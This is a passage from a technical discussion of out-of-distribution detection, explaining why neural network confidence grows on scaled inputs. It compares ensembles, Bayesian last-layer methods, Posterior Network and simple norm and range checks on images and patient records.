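*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the result, still for ReLU networks.

A score that converges as an input is scaled up can still converge to a value that marks the input as unfamiliar. Suppose five networks predict whether a patient will die, and a tester multiplies the patient's blood glucose by 10,000, which drives each network's confidence in its prediction to 100%. If all five predict survival, their averaged prediction has 100% confidence and their disagreement is zero. If three predict survival and two predict death, the averaged prediction has 60% confidence and the disagreement is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum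 of one bit. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, and a detector based on disagreement would flag the altered record in the second case.

Ulmer and Cinà's claim that these methods can't detect OOD data reliably therefore depends on more than the theorem. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, they found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. They suggest that the level at which uncertainty settles depends on how much the networks disagree, but leave studying this relationship to later work.

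The assumption that no matrix entry is zero fails where a logit doesn't respond to the scaled feature. Ulmer and Cinà associate this with decision boundaries that run parallel to the feature's axis. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points had a matrix with at least one zero entry, all of them in the same region.

In the scaled test, zero entries don't stop the softmax probabilities from converging, as long as the logits change linearly with F. For example, if the feature affects neither of two classes' logits and the gap between those logits is 1, the confidence stays at 73% for every factor. Zero entries can still break a stronger property that Ulmer and Cinà prove, that small changes to any of the inputs eventually stop affecting the prediction.

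Their argument also leaves out categorical features, since a yes-or-no field has no limit to approach.

### Smooth activations

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that GELU and the similar SiLU approach ReLU at large scale, in the sense that GELU(λt)/λ tends to ReLU(t) as λ grows.

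GELU(t) and ReLU(t) never differ by more than about 0.17. Because a network has a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, these differences can add up only to a limited amount. A GELU network's logits therefore stay within a constant of those of a ReLU network with the same weights, however large the input. If scaling a whole input makes the logit gap grow without limit in the ReLU network, it does so in the GELU network too, so Hein and colleagues' conclusion also holds for GELU networks under that condition.

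Measurements support this, although they come from regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to approximate x² for x between −3 and 3. A GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other. In this network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units kept growing in each direction. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. In a wider check, the outputs of 14 out of 15 trained networks grew without limit in both directions. The remaining network had only positive input weights, and its output flattened to a constant for large negative x.

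Networks with bounded activation functions behave differently. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A classifier with such activations has bounded logits, so as inputs are scaled up, its confidence converges to a value below 1, though possibly close to it.

### Layer normalisation and batch normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the outputs of a layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose it follows a linear layer with weights W and biases b. For the scaled input αx, unit j outputs αu_j + b_j, where u = Wx. Write ū and b̄ for the means of u and b across units. The normalised output is

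[α(u_j − ū) + (b_j − b̄)] / sd(αu + b),

where sd is the standard deviation across units. If the biases are zero, α appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels exactly. Otherwise the biases matter less and less as α grows, and the output tends to (u_j − ū)/sd(u), which doesn't contain α.

Take four units with u = (1, 3, −2, 2) and b = (1, −1, 0, 0).

| α | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
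|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.03 | −1.63 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.07 | −1.60 | 0.53 |

Increasing α from 1 to 10 noticeably changes the pattern that the later layers receive, but a further increase to 1,000 hardly changes it, so the confidence hardly changes either. The same cancellation occurs if the layer normalisation comes later in a ReLU network, because the outputs of the layers before it change linearly with α once α is large enough.

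Batch normalisation also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them for each unit across a batch of training inputs. At test time it normally uses stored values from training. If the stored mean is 0 and the stored standard deviation is 2, an output of 4 becomes 2 and an output of 40 becomes 20, so the tenfold difference remains. With stored values, batch normalisation is an affine function, so the network remains piecewise affine and the theorem applies. If someone leaves the software in training mode and feeds it a batch of scaled images, it recomputes the mean and standard deviation from that batch and removes most of the scaling, which can change the test result.

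Ziomek and colleagues proved a more general result about layer normalisation, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on a regression task. If such a network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere, its expected output over the random starting weights stays bounded however distant the input is. Without layer normalisation, the expected output is unbounded for some training sets. The guarantee depends on the training process, since they also show that no single bound covers every set of weights that minimises the training loss.

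In another test of the idea, networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms predicted a structural measurement for larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance in this measurement among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins in the training range, both kinds of network performed almost equally well.

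A classifier with bounded outputs can still be very confident, since a logit gap that never exceeds 10 allows a confidence of 99.995%. Layer normalisation can also make a scaled image produce nearly the same activations as a normal one. A detector that uses those activations then has little information to separate the two, and its AUROC on scaled copies may stay near 0.5. This is harmless if the image is a digit whose label stays the same after scaling.

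The effect of normalisation is more worrying when only one feature in a patient record is corrupted. As the scaling factor F grows, that feature dominates every unit of the first layer, and normalisation shrinks the other features' contributions towards zero. In the limit, the later layers receive a pattern that depends only on which feature the tester scaled and its sign. Every patient with a positive value for that feature then gets the same prediction, which could have high or low confidence.

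### Transformers, and evidence that predictions become constant

Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers share the limits of ordinary networks because every transformer block contains a small feed-forward network, commonly with GELU or a similar activation. However, they claim unbounded growth only for regression networks without normalisation layers, and transformers normally have layer normalisation throughout. A language model also has no direct counterpart to a scaled image, since each token it receives selects a fixed vector. The effect of scaling inputs is therefore mainly a question for transformers that take in pixels or measurements.

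In a common design, each block normalises its input and adds its output to a running sum. If the starting vector for a part of the image grows with α, the sum grows too, but each block still adds only a bounded amount. At a large enough α the blocks hardly change the sum, and a final normalisation removes its scale. The network's confidence should therefore converge instead of climbing towards 1, but most of the network has little influence on the value it converges to.

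Rocha and colleagues also report a finding by Kang and colleagues that seems to contradict the theorem. Across eight datasets, the predictions of convolutional networks and transformers moved towards the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss as inputs became less familiar. For a classifier with equally common classes, that constant prediction gives every class the same probability.

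To reconcile the two, Rocha and colleagues point out that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit and that normalisation bounds the activations. The point about normalisation is sound, but the one about softmax doesn't help, because softmax can still give a confidence of 100%. A simpler explanation is that the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and unfamiliar content need not make an input larger. A network can therefore become less confident on new kinds of object and more confident on familiar objects when the inputs are scaled up 1,000 times.

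### Uncertain weights

Bayesian networks offer a partial remedy. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues gave the weights of a two-class ReLU network a Gaussian distribution and proved a limit on confidence far from the data. If the logit gap then has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability of the leading class is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

z = m/√(1 + πv/8).

In the final region, the gap is roughly α times a quantity that depends on the weights. Scaling the input therefore also multiplies the effect of any error in the weights by α. The standard deviation of the gap grows linearly, as the mean does, so their ratio approaches a constant. With a mean of 0.5α and a variance of α², z tends to 0.5/√(π/8) ≈ 0.80 and the confidence to about 0.69.

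| α | Fixed weights | Variance α² | Variance α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Thinking of the Gaussian as an ensemble with infinitely many members helps explain the figure of 0.69. At a very large α, each member is certain of the class it predicts. A normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 is positive 69% of the time, so 69% of the members predict one class and 31% predict the other.

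The table also shows that capping confidence doesn't make it fall. With variance α² it rises from 0.60 to 0.69, so a detector based on confidence would still rank this scaled input as more familiar than the original. The disagreement between members, however, rises from about 0.13 bits to 0.89, and a detector based on that would rank the two correctly. (Near real training data the variance is usually much smaller, so confidence often starts high and does fall.)

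Kristiadi and colleagues proved that making only the last layer's weights uncertain is enough. They use a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its spread set by the curvature of the training objective there. This requires no retraining and, under the approximation given earlier, leaves the predicted classes unchanged because z always has the same sign as m.

The guarantee can be loose, however. For the last-layer version, the upper limit on confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−r)), with r = ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. With ‖μ‖ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.69. If the data fix the weights tightly in one direction and λ falls to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.9997. Widening the Gaussian lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident on ordinary data.

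### Variance that grows faster

Confidence falls to chance level only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues argued that confidence stays above chance because the network has a finite number of ReLU units. Once an input has passed the last unit's switching point, no more units turn on, and the variance grows only with the square of the distance.

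Their remedy is to add infinitely many units. With one input, imagine ReLU units at evenly spaced switching points c from zero outwards, each with a small independent random weight. An input at x turns on every unit with c < x, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)², so the total variance is proportional to ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3. The extra units don't change the mean, so the predicted classes stay the same. Because the variance grows cubically, the confidence tends to 0.5 as x grows, as the last column of the table shows. They proved that with more classes it tends to an equal probability for each. The added variance is negligible near zero, so ordinary predictions barely change if the training data is centred and shrunk around zero.

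With several inputs, the method averages the added variance over the features. It adds the features' contributions rather than multiplying them so that one extreme feature is enough to raise the uncertainty, as it must be in a test that scales one feature at a time. In the method's basic form, though, the added variance depends only on how large the input values are. The method therefore works much like a separate detector for large inputs, and the network itself is no better at recognising unfamiliar data.

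### Scores that fall with distance

Another way to avoid the problem is to use functions that approach zero far from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. Far from all training points, every term is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal and the prediction is nearly uniform.

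Hein and colleagues calculated a distance from the training data that guarantees nearly equal class probabilities. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. For ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. They presented this as proof that classifiers can meet the minimal requirement of being unsure far from the data, and called achieving the same in neural networks an important open problem.

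Normalised densities have a similar advantage. A density must integrate to 1, so it can't stay above a fixed positive level throughout an infinitely large region, and common choices such as the Gaussian fall towards zero in every direction. Ulmer and Cinà list density-based methods, including Charpentier and colleagues' Posterior Network, among possible ways forward. However, this advantage applies only in the space where the density is defined. If a method fits its density to a late layer's activations, the density falls only when scaling the input moves those activations away from those of the training data, and an earlier layer normalisation can keep them close.

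## Results on images fed at the wrong scale

Charpentier and colleagues designed Posterior Network so that its predictions would fall back to a guess where there are no training data. They tested this on images very far from the training data, made by skipping the division of pixel values by 255. Posterior Network scored almost perfectly, while several other methods did much worse than chance.

### How Posterior Network counts evidence

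An encoder network compresses each image to a short list of numbers z, six of them by default. For each class c, a normalising flow (a flexible density model that always integrates to 1) estimates p(z|c), the density of that class's training images at z. The method turns the density into a pseudo-count,

β_c = N_c · p(z|c),

where N_c is the number of training images in class c. It then adds one imaginary image per class and divides each class's count by the total to get a probability.

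Suppose there are ten classes with 3,600 training images each, and a photograph has a density of 0.05 for "cat" and zero for the other classes. The pseudo-count for "cat" is 3,600 × 0.05, or 180. Adding 1 for each class brings the total to 190, so the probability of "cat" is 181/190, or 95%. If the photograph is far from all training data, every density is close to zero, so the total drops to about 10 and each class gets about 10%. If the photograph looks equally like a cat and a dog, with a density of 0.025 for each, the total is still 190, but "cat" and "dog" each get about 48%.

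The example shows why Charpentier and colleagues compute two scores. The top probability, which they call aleatoric, is low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images, whereas the total count, which they call epistemic, is low only for unfamiliar ones.

Two of the rival models were Prior Networks, which also output a count for each class, but nothing ties those counts to a density or limits their total. A Prior Network learns to give a high count to the right class on ordinary images and a count of one to every class on OOD examples. Charpentier and colleagues thought it unrealistic to train on the real OOD data, so they used uniform noise from the valid pixel range. One figure caption gives the noise range as 0 to 255, possibly meaning the values before division. For digits, they also trained a version that used pictures of clothing as the OOD examples instead of noise.

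The other methods compared were dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and a single network trained to imitate such an ensemble. For dropout and the ensemble, the epistemic score was based on how much the probability of the predicted class varied between dropout runs or between the ensemble's networks.

### Scores on ordinary and raw images

The table gives the AUPR of the epistemic score in percent, with ID images as the positive class. The CIFAR-10 models are small convolutional networks. "Raw" means pixel values up to 255. The last two rows are not from the paper, and their derivation follows.

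| Method | SVHN | SVHN, raw | KMNIST | KMNIST, raw | Clothing | Clothing, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MNIST | MNIST | MNIST |
| Dropout | 41.7 | 47.1 | 93.0 | 32.0 | 95.0 | 27.5 |
| Ensemble | 55.2 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 42.3 | 96.8 | 37.7 |
| Imitated ensemble | 52.2 | 17.8 | 85.2 | 10.7 | 94.1 | 12.0 |
| Prior Network (KL) | 58.0 | 20.3 | 93.4 | 9.8 | 98.2 | 10.1 |
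| Prior Network (reverse KL) | 56.6 | 17.8 | 53.8 | 8.9 | 72.2 | 9.0 |
| The same, trained on clothing | – | – | 78.1 | 9.1 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Posterior Network | 72.8 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Chance | 31.6 | 31.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Lowest possible | 17.8 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

(KL and reverse KL are two training losses that measure the distance from the target counts in opposite directions.)

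The Prior Network trained on clothing recognised clothing perfectly at the right scale and fairly well at the wrong one, but it scored 9.1% on raw Japanese characters. Learning what clothing looks like did not protect it against large pixel values in general.

### Why a score of 9% means near-perfect separation

An AUPR can't reach zero. If a detector ranks two ID images and three OOD images from most to least familiar, the worst ranking puts all three OOD images first. Precision is then 1/4 at the first ID image and 2/5 at the second, so the AUPR is their average, 0.325.

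With m OOD images ranked ahead of all the ID images, precision at the k-th ID image is k/(m + k). Averaging this over a large test set gives a floor of approximately

1 + ((1 − π)/π) · ln(1 − π),

where π is the share of ID images in the test set.

The formula requires the sample counts. Charpentier and colleagues held out 20% of each dataset for testing, which is 12,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 14,000 digits, but they do not state how many OOD images they used, so those counts must be inferred. If they used the standard SVHN test set of 26,032 images, the floor is 17.76%, which is exactly what they report for the imitated ensemble on both scores and for the reverse-KL Prior Network's epistemic score. If they used all 70,000 KMNIST images, the floor is 8.84%, just under the 8.94% they report. If they used only KMNIST's 60,000 training images, the floor would be 10.1%, and the reported score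 would be impossible.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues report both measures for an ordinary digit classifier tested on uniform noise, which allows a check on the formula. The AUROC was 0.1%, an almost fully reversed ranking, and the AUPR was 59.8%. They had 8,000 digits for testing after setting some aside for tuning. If they used 2,000 noise images, as they did in another noise test, the formula also gives a floor of 59.8%. AUPRs of 60% and 9% can come from the same failure at different ID shares, even though the first looks respectable and the second looks terrible. This noise was at its normal scale, so a ranking can reverse even when every pixel stays within the valid range.

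An AUPR at the floor means that practically every raw house-number image got a higher total count than every CIFAR-10 photograph. The detector had separated the two sets, and reversing its scores would have raised the AUPR to nearly 100%. An AUPR slightly above the floor is less conclusive. For example, the KL Prior Network's 20.3% is compatible with an AUROC as high as about 0.2.

This mainly changes the explanation for the detectors' failure. An engineer who used one as intended, flagging images with low counts, would still have let through all the raw images. Permanently reversing the scores wouldn't help, because the same Prior Networks ranked ordinary house numbers in the right direction, with AUPRs of 57% to 58% against a chance level of 32%. Flagging counts far above those of the training images, as well as counts below them, might catch both kinds of image.

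The reversal fits the theorem on growing confidence, since a Prior Network's counts can grow along with its logits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that training on noise doesn't help because the noise covers only the valid pixel range, and raw images lie outside it.

### Ensembles, and the choice of network

The ensemble's epistemic AUPR fell from 96.5% to 42.3% on raw KMNIST, which is still above chance, but rose from 55.2% to 90.0% on raw SVHN. It probably rose because the ten CIFAR-10 networks became certain of different classes. The top probability of their average prediction was less effective at detecting raw SVHN, with an AUPR of only 63.2%.

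Changing the architecture reversed this result. When Charpentier and colleagues built the ensemble from VGG16, a much larger convolutional network, and used CIFAR-10's standard split, the epistemic AUPR on raw SVHN was 24.4%. That is below the roughly 28% expected by chance for those sample sizes, and the lowest possible value is about 15%. Tests on the small networks alone would have suggested that ensembles detect badly scaled photographs well.

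Posterior Network also did worse with VGG16, but by much less. Its epistemic AUPR on raw SVHN was 99.3% with the original split and 92.1% with the standard one. The larger encoder probably mapped some raw images close to the training data in the space of z.

Dropout with VGG16 gave the strangest result in the paper:

| Score | Ordinary SVHN | Raw SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 51.39 | 51.38 |
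| Epistemic | 53.64 | 53.66 |

Multiplying every pixel by 255 apparently had no effect with VGG16, whereas with the small network it had cut dropout's top-probability AUPR from 72.9% to 28.3%. The paper doesn't explain why. The reason may be batch normalisation, which VGG16 contained and the description of the small network doesn't mention. Dropout has to stay active at test time, and the usual software switch for this also puts batch normalisation in training mode, where it removes the scaling. The two columns would then differ only because of dropout's random choices, which is consistent with differences of 0.01 and 0.02. If so, the second column measures ordinary SVHN again and isn't evidence about how dropout responds to scale. Repeating the test with batch normalisation in test mode would settle the question.

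### Reversed rankings without any scaling

Charpentier and colleagues also tested two tabular datasets by leaving out classes during training and using them as OOD data. They did not scale these records, but some of the scores were still close to the lowest possible value.

Charpentier and colleagues left out two of the 11 classes in a dataset of motor-current measurements. If the classes are equally common and all the left-out records served as OOD data, random scores would give an AUPR of about 47%, and the lowest possible AUPR is about 29%. The imitated ensemble had an epistemic AUPR of 31.2%, the two Prior Networks 33.2% and 38.1%, dropout 40.6%, and Posterior Network 88.7%. Removing only Posterior Network's normalising flows lowered its score to 31.2%, so the flows were responsible for nearly all of its advantage.

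The other dataset describes small patches of outdoor photographs, and its missing class is "sky". Under the same assumptions, the floor is about 34%, and the imitated ensemble scored 35.8%.

They suggest that tabular data are harder for the rival methods because test records can fall outside the range of the training values. For example, sky is probably brighter than the bricks, grass and paths in the training data, so its brightness features would exceed the training maximum, though by far less than a factor of 255. The paper doesn't report how far the left-out records fell outside the range, so this explanation is untested. But it suggests that a model can become more confident on larger inputs even when the shift isn't artificial.

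### Letters five times too bright

Two years before Posterior Network, Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in digit classifiers when they multiplied the pixel values of their OOD images by 5. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units, with prediction entropy as the OOD score.

| Scaled OOD data | Ordinary network | Dropout | Sampled weights |
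|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 57.7 | 83.3 | 92.3 |
| Characters from many alphabets | 83.5 | 91.0 | 96.4 |
| Black-and-white photographs | 56.8 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.3 | 89.6 | 99.2 |
| Uniform noise | 95.1 | 94.8 | 99.7 |

The last column gives results for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the training steps and keeps many of the weight settings the network passes through. Wang and colleagues' own method trains a second network to generate such settings, which saves storage. It performed about as well, with an AUROC of 92.2% on the letters.

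With letters as the OOD data, the ordinary network's performance fell steadily as the scaling factor rose. Dropout's performance fell less, and the two methods with sampled weights changed least. At a factor of 5, the ordinary network's AUROC was still above 50%, so its ranking had weakened but not reversed. This is expected partway between the right scale and a very large factor, because unfamiliar content still lowers confidence while the extra brightness raises it.

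How the networks' predictions were combined also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced entropy with disagreement between the sampled networks, the AUROC for scaled letters rose from 92.3% to 97.8%. For dropout, it rose only from 83.3% to 83.4%. Dropout's networks all share one set of trained weights, which may limit how much they disagree about a bright image.

### Noise two thousand times too large

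Larger scaling factors do reverse the confidence ranking. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier whose training had already penalised confidence on outlier images. The training worked at normal scale, where the classifier's confidence on adversarial images, altered to raise it, was 1.5% and the AUROC was 100%. It gave no protection when those images were scaled far outside the normal range, where confidence was 99.7% and the AUROC was 3.4%.

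Uniform noise multiplied by 2,000 had the same effect. The table compares the original network with versions that received a Bayesian treatment after training.

| Method | Mean confidence on scaled noise (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.3 | 4.2 |
| Logits divided by a constant | 99.2 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain weights, last layer only | 5.4 | 100.0 |
| Uncertain weights, all layers (diagonal) | 58.5 | 76.1 |
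| Uncertain weights, all layers (Kronecker) | 51.8 | 77.6 |

("Diagonal" and "Kronecker" are two ways to approximate the covariance of the weights.)

On the wrongly scaled images, the last-layer method was still more confident than a pure guess (1%), but this didn't matter for detection because its average confidence on ordinary photographs was about 80%. It also did much better than the two methods that treated more of the weights as uncertain, so a more fully Bayesian method was not automatically better.

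In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues gave noise at the same scale to three other kinds of Bayesian network, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Average confidence was between 46% and 65%, and it fell to between 22% and 30% after they added their infinitely many extra ReLU units. The theoretical value for ten classes is 10%, and the gap is probably there because they averaged only ten random samples per image. If ten samples are each assigned to one of ten classes completely at random, the most common class gets 27.5% of them on average, which is the figure they report for two of the three extended networks on SVHN. More samples should bring average confidence closer to 10%.

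They also plotted the confidence of a last-layer Bayesian network on scaled copies of ordinary test images. Confidence never quite fell to that of a random guess on any of the four datasets, and it stayed furthest above that level on MNIST. With the extra units, it did fall to that level at a fairly small scaling factor.

### How much the out-of-domain test can decide

Charpentier and colleagues reasonably demand that a model should easily detect such distant data. If a method becomes more certain as its input becomes more absurd, users would want to know about that defect.

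Posterior Network also meets this demand largely by construction. Its density has to vanish at a great distance, so a score of 100% on raw images mostly confirms that the encoder passes the distance on to z. It is little evidence that the method recognises unfamiliar content. On SVHN at the right scale, Posterior Network's epistemic AUPR was 72.8%, while the ensemble scored 77.8% using its top probability. The ensemble was also slightly ahead on KMNIST at the right scale, 96.5% to 94.6%. The results on raw images, where Posterior Network leads 100% to 42%, would mislead someone choosing between the two for correctly scaled images.

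How much a detector's failure matters also depends on the rest of the pipeline, because a check on the range of pixel values would stop a raw image before it reached any of these detectors.

Milder tests can show whether uncertainty rises with the size of a shift. As the corruption of the CIFAR-10 photographs grew more severe, Posterior Network's total count fell more than any competing model's, and Charpentier and colleagues report that the competing models stayed about as confident even as their accuracy dropped. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a thesis on networks that predict sets of classes, Manchingal (2025) rotated a handwritten 3 by up to 90 degrees in each direction. The network's uncertainty was low up to about 30 degrees either way and high beyond that. The thesis also pairs MNIST with clothing and Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the same combinations that Charpentier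 and colleagues used at the right scale.

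## Whether the size of the input gives the shift away

Scaled copies of ordinary images differ from the originals only in their norm, so a test that compares the two measures how a detector responds to the norm and nothing else. (If the pipeline subtracts a mean after the scaling, the direction of the input vector changes too.)

A detector can still use an image's content to check whether its norm is unusual. A handwritten 1 takes less ink than an 8, so a 1 scaled by 1.3 might have the same norm as an ordinary 8, and only a detector that recognised the digit could detect that it was too bright. At a factor of 255, the norm alone is enough to detect the shift.

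### Checking the range of the pixels

Correctly prepared pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest check is to flag any image with a pixel above 1. This never flags a correctly prepared image, and it misses an image that skipped the division by 255 only if every original pixel value was 0 or 1, which would look completely black. The check needs no training, and on the raw images that Charpentier and colleagues used, it would score practically 100%, level with Posterior Network.

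Checking for pixels above 1 also works on most of the other scaled images. A letter multiplied by 5 has such a pixel if its brightest original pixel was above 0.2, which is true of practically any legible letter. Uniform noise multiplied by 2,000 has hundreds of them. The check becomes unreliable at small factors, since an image scaled by 1.1 exceeds the limit only if its brightest pixel was above about 0.91. It can't detect scaling down, but a second rule could flag images whose brightest pixel is unusually dim, such as an image divided by 255 twice, which has no pixel above 0.004.

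A programmer has to set the valid range for the check, whereas a network is supposed to learn what is normal from data. The comparison is still fair, because anyone who deploys an image classifier knows that range. The limits are less obvious for patient records, so the norm is more useful there.

### The norm of a patient record

Suppose a record has 588 features, as in the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, and each is an independent standard normal variable after standardisation. This is an idealisation, since real features are correlated and heavy-tailed. Each squared feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so their sum, the squared norm, has a mean of 588 and a standard deviation of √1,176, or about 34.3. The relative variation is small because hundreds of independent contributions average out.

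Multiplying the whole record by 1.1 multiplies its squared norm by 1.21. The average squared norm rises from 588 to 711.5, an increase of 3.6 standard deviations, so even a 10% change in scale is fairly easy to notice.

Multiplying one standardised feature with value z by a factor F adds (F² − 1)z² to the squared norm. At F = 10, this adds 396, or 11.5 standard deviations, for a patient with z = 2, but only about 25, or less than one standard deviation, for a patient with z = 0.5.

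A range check flags a record if any single feature is too far from zero. The table compares it with a check that flags records with large norms. Each check's limit is set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary records. The limits are about 671 for the squared norm and 4.3 in either direction for a single feature.

| Change to the record | Squared norm rises by over 3 standard deviations | Norm check flags | Range check flags |
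|---|---|---|---|
| All features × 1.1 | over 99% | 84% | 5% |
| One feature × 10 | 31% | 38% | 67% |
| One feature × 100 | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| One feature × 1,000 | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

A hospital could run both checks, since they are good at finding different errors. The range check is better at finding one corrupted value, which is harder to detect from the norm because the other 587 values also vary. The norm check is much better at finding a small change to every feature, because no single feature then looks unusual.

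As an OOD score, the norm has an AUROC of about 0.78 when one feature is multiplied by 10, 0.98 at a factor of 100 and above 0.99 at a factor of 1,000. Ulmer and colleagues hoped to see this steady rise, but most of their networks did not show it. These figures assume scaling after standardisation. If the tester scales before standardising, a patient with an average heart rate moves to 45 standard deviations above the mean in the earlier example. This raises the squared norm by 2,025, or 59 of its own standard deviations, which makes the shift trivial to detect.

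Correlation between features makes the norm less useful. In the extreme case, the 42 features that come from each of the 14 clinical variables would be identical copies, and the squared norm would be 42 times a sum of 14 independent squares. Its mean would still be 588, but its standard deviation would be 222 instead of 34.3. Scaling the whole record by 1.1 would then move the average squared norm by only about half a standard deviation, and scaling one feature by 10 would move the squared norm by at least three standard deviations for about 1% of patients instead of 31%. Real records fall between this case and full independence.

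Heavy tails mainly affect the range check. Under a normal distribution, a feature lies beyond 4.3 standard deviations about once in 58,000 measurements. If very sick patients produce such values more often, the limits must be wider to keep false alarms at 1%, and the check will miss smaller errors. A tester can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting both limits from the training records, for example by putting the limit on the norm at the value that 1% of those records exceed.

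A Gaussian fitted to the training records can account for correlation as well as size. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), one of the two density baselines that Ulmer and colleagues tested, fits such a Gaussian and scores each record by its log-probability. It was one of the few methods whose AUROC didn't fall as the scaling factor rose. This is expected, because a Gaussian's log-probability falls with the square of an extreme value.

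### Averages over a batch

Averaging the squared norm over many records makes much smaller changes of scale detectable. In the idealised case, the mean squared norm of 100 records has a standard deviation of 3.43. Scaling every record by 1.01 raises that mean by 11.8, or 3.4 standard deviations, while it raises a single record's squared norm by only a third of that norm's standard deviation. If the features fall into 14 groups of identical copies, the same sensitivity requires 4,200 records.

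A 1% change in scale would probably harm few predictions. The mean squared norm can also mislead about how many records have changed. If one record in 100 has a feature with z = 1 multiplied by 1,000, the mean rises from 588 to about 10,600, but the median hardly moves. Comparing the two therefore helps to distinguish a single typing error from a fault that affects every record.

Ulmer and colleagues used another simple batch statistic when they chose groups of patients to hold out of training. They ran Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, on every feature and reported the percentage that differed significantly between each group and the rest of the training data. Newborns had the highest percentage. A hospital can use such a test to find which measurements have changed, which it can't do with a single norm. But it needs to correct for the number of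 features, because at a 5% significance level about 29 of 588 would differ significantly by chance.

### Changes that leave the norm alone

Suppose a software update swaps two columns, so that a model receives standardised heart rates as temperatures and vice versa. Every record keeps the same norm, because the squares add up to the same total in any order. A range check on the standardised values would usually miss the error too. A range check on the original units would catch it, because a body temperature of 80 °C is impossible.

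A record can also be unusual because of how its values combine, even if each value is ordinary. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, such as a patient's average heart rate over two overlapping periods. Values of (1.5, 1.5) are unremarkable, but (1.5, −1.5) would mean the heart rate was well above average in one period and well below it in the other. Both pairs have a norm of 2.1, but their squared Mahalanobis distances, which take the correlation into account, are 2.4 and 45.

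Images of new classes at ordinary brightness are the most important case for image classifiers. A picture of a shoe can have the same norm as a picture of a digit, so a detector that uses only the norm could get a perfect score on scaled digits and still miss every shoe like this.

### Typical inputs and likely inputs

For d standardised features, the log-density of the standard Gaussian is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

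The formula depends on the input only through its norm ‖x‖, so a detector that flags low density under this model only checks whether a record's norm is too large. Shrinking a record always raises its density, even when the result is unusually small. With 588 features, multiplying a record by 0.9 lowers its squared norm by an average of 3.3 standard deviations, which makes it about as unusual as multiplying it by 1.1 would. The density is highest for a patient who is exactly average on all 588 features, and such a patient is unlikely ever to appear.

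Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain why samples rarely fall near the centre, where density is highest. The region around the centre has very little volume, so nearly all samples come from a thin shell at a distance of about √d, which is 24.2 for 588 features. Their example is a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the model never look plain grey.

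They call a set of inputs typical if its average log-density is close to what the model's own samples would have. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ centred on zero, a single input is typical when

½ |d − ‖x‖²/σ²| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. This is a norm check that works in both directions, so it would flag records multiplied by 0.9 as well as by 1.1.

For a more complex density model, their test works on a batch.

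1. Average −log p(x) over the training data to estimate the model's entropy, the value expected for ordinary data.
2. Draw many random batches from held-out ordinary data and record how far each batch's average lies from the entropy.
3. Set the tolerance so that 99% of those batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average falls outside the tolerance on either side.

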